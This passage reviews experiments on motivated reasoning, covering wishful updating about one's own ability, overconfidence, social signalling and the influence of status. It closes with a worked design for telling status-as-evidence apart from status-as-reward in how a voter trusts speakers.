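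Thaler (2021), in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*, suggests that the bias is hard to measure precisely in experiments of this kind. The researcher has to estimate two responses, both noisy and usually too small, and then look for a difference between them. The researcher could easily miss a real bias. But a small study is more likely to report a bias that is not there, so this imprecision is no reason to trust positive results more than the others.

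In 2022, Christoph Drobner proposed a better explanation, which predicts when the bias appears. In his experiment, people favoured good news over bad when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, and treated the two alike when they did. This makes sense if people want to think highly of themselves but do not want to be disappointed soon afterwards. The pattern is harder to explain by a fixed difficulty with probabilities, though people may also take more care over their answers when they expect to see the right ones.

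Experiments conflict on whether vague evidence also makes it easier for people to believe what they want. It might be expected to, since Kunda argued that people do this only if they can make a reasonable case for the belief. According to Qiao, people in one experiment on self-image showed the strongest preference for good news when they knew exactly how reliable the feedback was, and none when its reliability was unclear. In another experiment, about avoiding losses, people showed more wishful thinking when the evidence was ambiguous.

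Psychologists have had a similar dispute about risks such as illness and card fraud. In experiments, people who learn that a danger is less common than they thought tend to revise their estimates more than people who learn that it is more common. Shah and colleagues argued that this apparent optimism is not real. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' methods were flawed, and reported the bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events. Burton and colleagues (2022) also challenged the bias, finding a similar pattern for neutral events, where optimism could not explain it. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a repeat of that study that did not find the pattern, which makes a statistical fault a less likely explanation for the apparent optimism.

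### Forgetting bad news and explaining it away

The experiments described so far measure people's beliefs within minutes of the feedback. Zimmermann (2019) tracked beliefs for longer. Good feedback had a lasting effect on people's opinion of themselves, but the effect of bad feedback wore off. People also didn't remember the two kinds of feedback equally well. An experiment that ends the same afternoon could therefore find balanced updating in people whose confidence recovers a few weeks later.

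Forgetting bad feedback does not by itself show a motive. Someone who has long thought of herself as clever may find a compliment easier to remember because it fits with her other memories. Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias, which suggests that some could have taken the bad feedback into account all along. As with the paid survey questions about the economy, though, the money may have worked by making people search their memories harder.

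People can also accept bad news and decide that it doesn't matter. Christoph Drobner and Sebastian Goerg found that people who received more bad messages about an IQ test described the test as less important to them and said they had put less effort into it. This was true even among people with the same score, who received different numbers of bad messages only by chance. The messages came after the test, so they could not have affected how hard people had tried.

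Some of this could still be sensible. A student with excellent marks who does badly on a short test has some reason to doubt the test, just as a reader with good grounds for a belief may doubt a study that contradicts it. She may also be unsure how hard she tried and take the bad result as a clue to her effort. These explanations account less well for how much she cares about the result. A researcher who asks only about her rank would miss this response, because she may estimate her rank accurately.

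### Counting the same praise twice

Exley and Kessler found that people count repeated information twice when it gives them an excuse to be selfish. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) tested whether people make the same mistake when judging their own intelligence.

Participants had five minutes for 20 visual puzzles and then estimated their chance of scoring in the top half. The computer prepared two independent reports on each participant, one blue and one green, each with a two in three chance of being correct. A computer character called Ann passed on the blue report. Another, called Bob, passed on the blue or the green report, with equal probability, and did not reveal which. If Ann and Bob disagreed, Bob must have used the green report, but if they agreed, the participant had to judge how likely Bob was to have repeated the blue one.

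If someone thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top half and receives two messages that agree, she should put the probability that the second message repeats the first at 64%, whether the news is good or bad. Participants generally put this probability too low, so they gave the second message too much weight. They also thought that two pieces of good news were about 4 percentage points more likely to be independent than two pieces of bad news.

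A gap of that size can arise without wishful thinking. Someone who gives herself a 70% chance should expect independent reports to agree on good news more often than on bad. By Bayes's rule, she should put the chance that the reports are independent at 38% if both are good and 33% if both are bad. Bolte and Fan therefore needed a comparison group with the same priors. They asked some participants about a ball drawn from a set of 20, each marked TOP or BOTTOM. The share of TOP balls matched the chance that the participant had given herself, so someone who had said 70% saw 14 TOP balls. These participants showed no such gap, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

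Because the priors matched, this is some of the clearest evidence that self-image can cause what looks like an ordinary reasoning error. The effect was too small to measurably change what people believed about their scores. Bolte and Fan suggest that their very simple set-up may have made such a change hard to detect. Outside the laboratory, someone who hears the same compliment from five colleagues can more easily forget that all five heard it from one manager.

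### Men, women and their scores

In his True News and Fake News experiment on political bias, Thaler also asked people to guess how many of 100 other participants they had outscored. They then judged the same kind of uninformative message about their guess that he used for the political questions.

Men expected to beat 55% of the others but beat 49.5%. Women expected to beat 44.5% and beat 45.4%, so their guesses were accurate on average. Women trusted good and bad news about their scores equally, while men trusted good news more. The gap between men's ratings of the two kinds of message was about 11 points larger than the gap between women's. On politics, men and women were biased to a similar degree.

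If the men had simply been worse at handling uninformative messages, they should have been more biased than the women about politics too, but they were not. Thaler concludes that the sexes are about equally prone to motivated reasoning but that men want more strongly to outperform others. The difference between the sexes remained when Thaler checked whether the men had understated their first guesses, using the same method as on the political questions.

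The finding may not apply to other kinds of test. The questions were about politics and current events, which people may think men should be good at. Ertac found that men and women responded differently to good and bad news on a verbal task but not on a mathematical one. In Mobius and colleagues' experiment, women responded less than men to both good and bad news, but their preference for good news did not differ clearly from men's. In Thaler's study, some women may also have flattered themselves while others ran themselves down, which would not show up in the women's average.

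### Wishes and competing explanations

News about ability often has more than one explanation. A team's bad result may be due to the team member judging it or to her teammate, and Qiao cites an experiment in which people interpreted such results in ways that protected their self-image. Qiao's own experiment, with 193 students at Purdue University, tested how a wish affects the choice between explanations. It used money instead of self-image, which allowed tighter control.

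The students saw two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y full of purple and orange balls. A computer chose a cart and an urn at random and drew one ball. The students saw its colour and stated the chance that it came from an urn X. In one problem, the ball was equally likely to come from any of the four urns.

| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Chance of drawing purple from this cart | Chance of urn X if the ball is purple |
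|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 60% | 29% |

Under Bayes's rule, a person who sees a purple ball considers both carts but gives more weight to cart B, which was more likely to produce it. The answer is 49%. Assuming that the ball came from cart B and ignoring cart A is simpler and gives 29%.

Suppose the student wants the answer to be X, and this wish multiplies the odds of X by a motive factor of 1.75. If she considers both carts, the probability she gives X rises from 49% to 63%. If she picks one cart, the wish also makes cart A seem to explain the ball slightly better than cart B, so she switches carts and the probability rises from 29% to 83%. The wish has a much larger effect in the second case because she uses only one explanation at a time.

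Each student did 27 tasks in which both urns paid the same and 27 in which urn X paid about 13 cents more. They could also win a larger prize for accurate answers. Qiao used only the equal-pay tasks to classify 132 students as considering both carts, 33 as picking the better-fitting one, and 28 as hardly changing their minds. The extra payment raised the probability students gave for urn X by 0.5 points in the first group, which could be due to chance, and by 8.4 points in the second. Across all students, the rise was 1.7 points.

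An average can therefore hide a strong bias in a minority, which may be one reason experiments like Barron's find so little. The result also makes it harder to treat limited reasoning and motivated reasoning as alternatives. People can consider one explanation at a time just to save effort, without wanting a particular answer, but those who do are more easily misled by what they want to believe.

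This evidence is still thin. The students never reported which cart they had in mind, so Qiao inferred it from their answers. The theory predicts more switching when the two carts explain the ball almost equally well. The students did switch more in those cases, but the difference could be due to chance. When Qiao allowed some types of student to make larger random errors than others, the second group grew to 63 people and its effect fell to 4.9 points, still clearly larger than the first group's. Nobody's opinion of themselves was at stake, so a similar experiment with two explanations for a poor test score would be a useful next step.

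### Private answers for money

In most of these experiments, as with Thaler's political questions, participants answered privately and for money, so any bias they showed did not depend on winning immediate approval from friends.

The researcher still sees the answers. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have bet on themselves to make a good impression, or because they like to feel in control of whether they win. The money did little to deter overstatement, since a student in their second experiment who overstated her chances by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* lists many other studies that used the same method of payment, including those by Coutts and by Mobius and colleagues.

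A preference for betting on oneself could explain part of the 67% average in Benoît and colleagues' second experiment. It is less of a problem for studies of how people respond to good and bad news. If it multiplies a person's stated odds by the same factor every time, it cancels out when the researcher compares that person's answers before and after a message. But a wish to impress the researcher may vary more, because agreeing with bad news can be more embarrassing than keeping quiet about good news.

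Participants may also have had an audience in mind. A student whose parents always praised her for being clever may defend that view of herself out of habit. And most of these experiments asked people how they ranked against others, which is close to asking about their status. Burks and colleagues made a more direct comparison between the wish for a good self-image and the wish to impress other people.

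Some participants refused to learn their results, which is harder to explain as an attempt to impress others. At the end of their experiment, Mobius and colleagues let students bid for completely reliable information about their own performance. About 10% were willing to pay to avoid it. The researchers already had the scores, so students could not look better to them by staying ignorant. Someone who cared only about the truth would also not pay to avoid information that was available for free.

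A few students may have misunderstood the bidding. But less confident students were more likely to refuse, and because the earlier messages depended partly on luck, Mobius and colleagues could check that low confidence was a cause of the refusals. Some students may have feared that a bad result would discourage them from studying. That would be a practical reason to avoid the news, but they would still want to believe something for a reason other than its truth.

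## Varying status, track record and audience

People may overrate themselves because thinking well of themselves is pleasant, or because they want others to think well of them. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, compared these two explanations with a third, that people reason correctly from incomplete information. They tested 1,063 trainee truck drivers at a school in the American Midwest, and published a revised version in 2013 as *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*.

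### Truck drivers rank themselves

In groups of 20 to 30, the trainees took a visual-pattern IQ test and a practical arithmetic test. They were halfway through a two-week course, so they already knew the people they were competing with. Before and after each test, every trainee guessed which fifth of the group his score would fall in, and earned $2 for each correct guess. The researchers promised that the employer would not see anyone's answers. Well over 60% of the trainees put themselves in the top two fifths, and very few put themselves in the bottom two.

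Benoît and Dubra had proved that people can produce a lopsided pattern like this without making a mistake, but Burks and colleagues worked out a limit on how lopsided it can be. If all the trainees start from the same prior, follow Bayes's rule and honestly name the fifth they most probably belong to, then trainees who belong in the middle fifth must choose it at least as often as trainees from any other fifth do. If trainees from the bottom fifth chose the middle more often, anyone about to answer "middle" would more probably belong at the bottom than in the middle, and should say so.

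The answers broke this rule. On the arithmetic test, 18% of the trainees in the middle fifth placed themselves in the middle, compared with 27% of those in the fifth below and 40% of those in the bottom fifth. As the fifths are roughly equal in size, about 38% of the people who chose the middle belonged at the bottom, and only 17% belonged in the middle. They would have won the $2 about twice as often by answering "bottom". Burks and colleagues then simulated 100,000 groups of honest Bayesian trainees, using the version of the theory that best fitted the data. Only about one simulation in 1,000 deviated from the theory as much as the real arithmetic answers, and about five in 1,000 deviated as much as the IQ answers.

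The result rules out the combination of Bayes's rule, a shared prior and honest answers, but doesn't rule out any one of them alone. A trainee who misjudged how well truck drivers do at arithmetic could have broken the rule without wanting to be clever.

To test the self-image explanation, Burks and colleagues used a prediction from models by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Bruce Weinberg. In these models, a person enjoys being fairly sure that she is able, and once she is, she stops looking for information because it could only spoil that belief. A person with a low opinion of herself keeps looking because she has no such belief to spoil. As a result, some people whose early results were lucky never find out that they are ordinary, and too many people end up thinking they are good.

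After each test, the researchers asked most of the trainees whether they wanted to learn their exact score and rank when they collected their pay. Confident trainees were more likely to say yes, the opposite of what the models predict. Among trainees with similar scores, the chance of saying yes rose by 3 percentage points on the IQ test and almost 6 on the arithmetic test for each fifth higher that a trainee ranked himself. Their actual performance on the test made almost no difference.

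This is good evidence against those models, but people can protect their self-image in other ways. Someone who enjoys good news about herself will ask for it when she expects it. Burks and colleagues suggest that the trainees enjoyed confirming their high opinion of themselves, and in the experiment by Mobius and colleagues it was also the less confident students who tended to avoid the truth.

The third explanation, social signalling, assumes that people differ in how much they care whether others think them clever. Those who care a lot overstate their ability, even if they lose money or get found out. Listeners know that some people exaggerate, but a confident statement still impresses them a little because other people are honest.

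Burks and colleagues measured this concern with a personality scale called social potency, which reflects how much a person wants to lead and dominate. Among trainees who scored above the median on it, 55% put themselves in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 33% of the rest. In both groups, 20% actually belonged there. Wanting to be close to other people, which the questionnaire measured separately, made no such difference, so sociable people in general were not more confident. Trainees who worried easily and felt vulnerable had lower self-ratings than other trainees.

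The gap of 22 points probably overstates the effect of social potency. When Burks and colleagues controlled for test scores and the other personality traits, trainees at the 75th percentile on the scale were about 9 points more likely to claim a place in the top fifth than those at the 25th. The link is also a correlation. Confident people may become leaders, or people who describe themselves flatteringly in a questionnaire may do the same when they guess their rank. Burks and colleagues add that they cannot tell from their data whether the dominant trainees believed what they said or were lying.

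### Telling people that they will have to impress someone

Researchers can avoid the first of these problems by changing the motive themselves. In one of the six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Anderson and colleagues prompted some people to want status, and those people rated themselves higher on skills that bring status in business. In other studies in the series, overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent, and they gained more status in their groups than others did, in both the short and longer term. Overconfidence can therefore bring a reward, as the theory of status as reward requires.

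The participants in the prompting study were thinking about status, but nobody was going to judge them. By contrast, in *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test and then told half of them that they could earn €15 later by persuading "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately stated the chance that they had finished in the top two of a group of four. The researchers paid for these answers using a method that rewards people most for stating the probability they really believe.

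Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of finishing in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others put it at 57.8%. Both figures are too high, since exactly half of the participants could finish there. The difference of 4.2 points has a 95% interval from almost zero to 8.4, and it is not statistically significant without one unusually modest participant. But the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. Going by these averages, the prospect of an interview multiplied people's odds by about 1.2 in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second. Thaler's political messages implied a motive factor of about the same size.

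This design is strong because the announcement gave no information about how anyone had done on the test. Participants were randomly chosen to hear it, so the two groups should have had similar priors and similar memories of the test. The interviews had not yet taken place and the interviewers never saw the private answers, so lying to the researchers at that point would only have lost participants money.

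But the inflated opinion may be an accidental result of looking for material to use, as with people who argue for an assigned side. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found some evidence of a slanted search. Their participants also overrated their performance more when they expected to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to bring good news.

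Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence helps contestants persuade employers. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that indicated, with 75% accuracy, whether she was in the top two. Some people with the same result therefore became more confident than others by luck. An increase of 10 points in private confidence raised the employers' estimate of a contestant's chances by about 3 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.7. Contestants could say only one sentence, stating how likely they thought it was that they had done well, and confidence seems to have influenced employers through the contestants' manner as much as through the number they gave. Soldà and colleagues likewise found that more confident people were better at persuading others.

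Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some employers a short lesson in detecting lies, and confidence had no clear effect on these employers. This result does not fit so well with the idea that people deceive themselves because liars give themselves away. If that were the reason, sincere confidence should be most useful against someone who is good at spotting lies.

### Saying it out loud

In that experiment the audience came later, whereas in *Image and Misreporting* (Ewers and Zimmermann, 2015) people answered in front of one. Participants introduced themselves to each other and took a quiz of 20 general knowledge questions. They then said whether they had done better or worse than the average of 95 earlier participants, and earned €5 if they were right. Some only entered their answer on a computer. Others knew as they entered it that they would have to stand up, give their name and read it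 to the room.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ewers and Zimmermann report that 48% of the 47 people who answered privately said they were better than average, compared with 68% of the 48 who had an audience. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. The observed gap came mostly from people who had done badly. Among those with fewer than 13 correct answers, 27% claimed to be better than average in private and 57% in public. Among those with more than 15, the figures were 69% and 72%.

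A little vanity could be enough to produce this. As with paid survey questions, people may accept a small loss to give an answer they do not believe. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that she beat the average expects to lose only €1 by claiming that she did.

Results from a third group suggest that many participants did not believe what they said. People in this group also announced their answers, but they knew the experimenter would then tell the room whether each answer was correct. They claimed to be better than average less often than people whose answers nobody would check. People who had convinced themselves would have had no reason to fear the check, although expecting it may also have made participants think harder about how they had done.

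In the audience sessions, 56% of people thought others had overstated their performance, compared with 26% in the private sessions. Yet when the same people imagined hiring a worker based on these statements, nobody in the audience sessions chose the worker who said "worse than average".

Ewers and Zimmermann show that an audience changes what people say, and Schwardmann and van der Weele show that expecting an audience can change what people privately report when they are paid to be honest. A researcher studying the voter would need to measure both what she tells her friends and what she reports privately. If she tells them that the economy got worse and then bets that it improved, their approval has affected what she says to them but not what she believes.

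### Giving people status at random

*Social status and motivated beliefs* (2022) examines how people's own status affects what they believe about their ability. It combines data that follow a group of people over time with two experiments, and concludes that status affects achievement partly through these beliefs. *Believe Me, You are (not) that Bad* (Gonzalez Jimenez, 2016) appears to describe an early version of the experiments.

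Gonzalez Jimenez gave students a test of abstract reasoning, randomly assigned them to a high-status or a low-status group, marked the difference with a short ceremony, and tested them again. The students continued to receive private feedback on their performance. Among those who had done badly on the first test, students in the high-status group scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on the second than students in the low-status group, and they set themselves targets as high as those of the best students. Students who had done well on the first test did well again and set high targets in either group.

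Status was assigned by chance, so it gave students no evidence about their ability. If they had mistaken it for evidence, low status should have discouraged the good students about as much as high status encouraged the weak ones. It did not, and Gonzalez Jimenez concludes that people use status only when it flatters them. A second experiment, which gave high status to the students who had earned it, supports this conclusion, because the weak students, without the flattering signal, fell well behind the strong ones.

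The targets are a poor measure of belief, though. Gonzalez Jimenez did not pay students for accurate predictions, so a target may be a hope. A student just honoured in public may aim higher because she is in a good mood or feels she ought to deserve the honour. The honour did change something, since scores improved, but more effort would be enough to explain the improvement.

### Following a partner who knows no more than you do

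None of these experiments tests how people treat a speaker with high status. The effect of status is hard to separate from that of competence because respected people usually know more, or seem to. Chudek and colleagues found that young children were more likely to copy an adult whom other people had watched than one whom other people had ignored, but the children had little other information about the adults. If people are drawn to high-status speakers only because they take status as a sign of competence, the preference should disappear once they know exactly how competent the speaker is.

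Zakharov and Bondarenko came close to testing this in *Social Status and Social Learning*. They paired up 184 people, almost all students in Moscow, and randomly made one person in each pair the "allocator" and the other the "receiver". The allocator repeatedly decided how to divide a sum of money, and the receiver had to accept the split. The pairs then played ten rounds of a guessing game. In each round, a computer picked a whole number between −7 and 7 and showed each player that number plus a random error. Each player guessed the number, saw the partner's guess, and guessed again. The players knew that their clues were equally reliable, and the screen reminded them which of them was the allocator.

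A player who makes the best use of the information should choose a second guess of roughly

0.33 × own clue + 0.65 × partner's first guess

The partner's guess counts for more than the player's own clue because he should already have cut his clue by about half to allow for error. For example, if her clue is 6 and he guesses 2, her second guess should be about 3.

Players gave much less weight to their partners' guesses than this. But receivers gave an allocator's guess no more weight than allocators gave a receiver's. The estimated difference was close to zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.09 either way. How much status a player thought the partner had in life generally also made no difference. One would expect this of people who treat status as evidence, because a partner's status adds no information when both players are equally informed.

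The experiment is still a weak test. The allocators did not feel clearly superior to the receivers afterwards, so the researchers may have created too little status to matter. Control over a sum of money is also closer to dominance than to prestige. And nobody earned anything by agreeing with a partner. The theory of status as reward doesn't predict that people will follow a high-status partner when doing so brings no approval, so this experiment doesn't count against it either.

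Players who saw themselves as higher in status did give their partners' guesses less weight, by about 0.08 for each standard deviation. Zakharov and Bondarenko explain this with a model in which people of low status like to conform to people of high status, but then the partner's status should have mattered too. People who feel important may instead trust their own judgement more. Most players already gave their partners' guesses too little weight, so those who felt important probably earned less as a result.

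### A design that varies all three

To separate the two theories, a researcher has to run one experiment that varies the speaker's status, what people know about the speaker's track record, and who will see the answer. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers.

The voter hears a claim about a job training scheme in a distant state. She has no opinion on the scheme, so she starts at even odds. The speaker is either an economist whom her friends admire or someone they have never heard of. She learns either nothing about the speaker's record or that the speaker has been right on 70% of such claims, both when the schemes worked and when they failed. She also knows beforehand either that her friends will see her answer or that nobody will. This makes eight versions, and each participant gets one at random.

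Suppose first that she treats status as evidence, as Levy's voters do. Without a track record, she might give the admired economist's claim a likelihood ratio of 4 and the unknown speaker's a ratio of 1.5, which takes her to 80% and 60%. Once she knows that both speakers are right 70% of the time, the ratio for both is 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3, and she should say 70% both times, whether or not her friends are the audience.

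Suppose that status works only as a reward. She gives an unfamiliar speaker's claim a ratio of 1.5 whoever makes it, but agreeing with the admired economist in front of her friends has a motive factor of 1.5. When she knows the record, she says 78% in public (odds of 2.3 × 1.5, or 3.5 to 1) and 70% in private. The table also shows what happens if status works in both ways at once.

| Speaker | Known record | Who sees her answer | Status as evidence | Status as reward | Both |
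|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admired | None | Nobody | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Admired | None | Friends | 80% | 69% | 86% |
| Unknown | None | Nobody | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Unknown | None | Friends | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Admired | Right 70% of the time | Nobody | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Admired | Right 70% of the time | Friends | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Unknown | Right 70% of the time | Nobody | 70% | 70% | 70% |
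| Unknown | Right 70% of the time | Friends | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In daily life, people mostly hear speakers whose track records they don't know, and they discuss what they hear with friends. Under these conditions, both theories predict that the admired economist will persuade the voter more than the unknown speaker will, so ordinary observation does little to tell the theories apart. Their predictions differ when the voter knows the speakers' track records and her friends are watching.

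The unknown speaker may look unnecessary, since the answers about him hardly vary. But an audience can affect people in ways that have nothing to do with status. It may make them think harder, as in the experiments that Kunda reviewed, or make them cautious, so that they drift towards 50%. The researcher can remove any effect that is the same for both speakers by calculating

motive factor = (odds for admired speaker in public ÷ odds for admired speaker in private) ÷ (odds for unknown speaker in public ÷ odds for unknown speaker in private)

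With the figures in the table, this is (3.5 ÷ 2.3) ÷ (2.3 ÷ 2.3), or 1.5. If an audience cut everyone's odds by a tenth, both ratios in brackets would shrink by a tenth, and the answer would still be 1.5.

The researcher should also follow Schwardmann and van der Weele by collecting a private, paid answer from each voter when she expects to face her friends but has not yet done so. The researcher can separately record what she later says aloud. If she gives 70% in the paid answer but tells her friends 78%, she is being polite.

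An experiment of this kind has to be large. In the study by Schwardmann and van der Weele, people's answers had a standard deviation of 18 to 20 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8 points would require about 200 people in each of the four versions with a known record. If the true motive factor is 1.2, closer to what Schwardmann and van der Weele found, the gap shrinks to under 4 points and each version needs more than 900 people.

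The test would be sharper if the friends who will see the answer despised the economist. If the voter wants their approval, her odds should fall to 2.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.6 to 1, and she should say 61%. Few other explanations predict that the same claim from the same speaker, with the same record, will persuade her more or less depending on who will read her answer.

### Ways the design could mislead

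People may not use the track record. If the voter still says 80% for the admired economist and 60% for the unknown speaker after reading that both are right 70% of the time, she may have skimmed the record or forgotten it. The researcher can check by showing some participants a 50% record and others a 90% record. If the two groups' answers hardly differ, the researcher can learn little about motives from comparing the speakers.

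She may also have good reason to rely only partly on the track record. Suppose her first impression of the economist counts as much with her as a record of eight correct claims out of ten, and her first impression of the unknown speaker counts as much as a record of six out of ten. Then she learns that each speaker got seven out of ten claims right.

| Record shown for each speaker | Admired economist | Unknown speaker |
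|---|---|---|
| 7 right out of 10 | 15 out of 20, or 75% | 13 out of 20, or 65% |
| 70 right out of 100 | 78 out of 110, or 71% | 76 out of 110, or 69% |

A short track record leaves a 10-point gap even without motivated reasoning, and a long one nearly removes it. Studies that describe a speaker as "usually right", without saying how often or over how many cases, let first impressions influence people's judgments even more.

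The opposite error is to conclude too much when public and private answers don't differ. Like the girl who learned to trust pastors, the voter may agree with the economist out of a habit she formed when agreeing won her approval, and say 78% in both settings. Her answers would then look like those of someone who ignores track records, and the calculation above would give a motive factor of 1. Testing her repeatedly after she has moved to a new town and made new friends would be more informative than testing her without her friends in the room, but few researchers can run a study for that long.

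Shared interests cause another problem, because a speaker whom her friends admire probably belongs to her circle and wants much the same things from the government as she does. She can't judge from a speaker's record of 70% on distant training schemes whether he would be honest about a tax that falls on her town and not on his. If she trusts the admired speaker more on such a question, she is reasoning as sensibly as the listener who doubted the senator. This extra trust should appear in private as well as in public, so the calculation removes it, unless seeing her friends reminds her what her own side has at stake. The safest topics are ones on which neither speaker has anything to gain, though her friends are also least likely to care what she thinks about those topics.

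The audience can also give the voter information, because when she learns that her friends will read her answer, she may start thinking about what they believe and count their opinion as evidence. The people whom Rathje and colleagues paid to spot what their party would like could have done the same. A researcher can reduce the problem by using friends who know nothing about the claim and telling the voter so.

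The hardest problem is that people's trust in a speaker may depend on what the speaker says. Oprea and Yuksel paired people who had done about equally well on a test and let each see how the other's beliefs about the results changed. Participants responded far more to a partner's beliefs when these were flattering, and partners made each other more overconfident. This pattern did not appear when the information came from an objective public signal, or when participants had no stake in the answer. Oprea and Yuksel's explanation is that people judge others to be more accurate when those others say something welcome.

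If the voter does the same, she will find reasons to believe the 70% record when the economist says what her friends want to hear, and to doubt it when he doesn't. Asking her how much she trusts him and adjusting for her answer would hide the motive, as it did with the reader who decided that the newspaper was biased. The researcher has to fix the record in a way she cannot dispute, for instance by having a computer draw the speaker's claim from an urn in which seven in ten claims are correct. But a speaker who only reads out a drawn claim has very little status left to study, so removing every doubt about his accuracy may also remove what made people want to agree with him.
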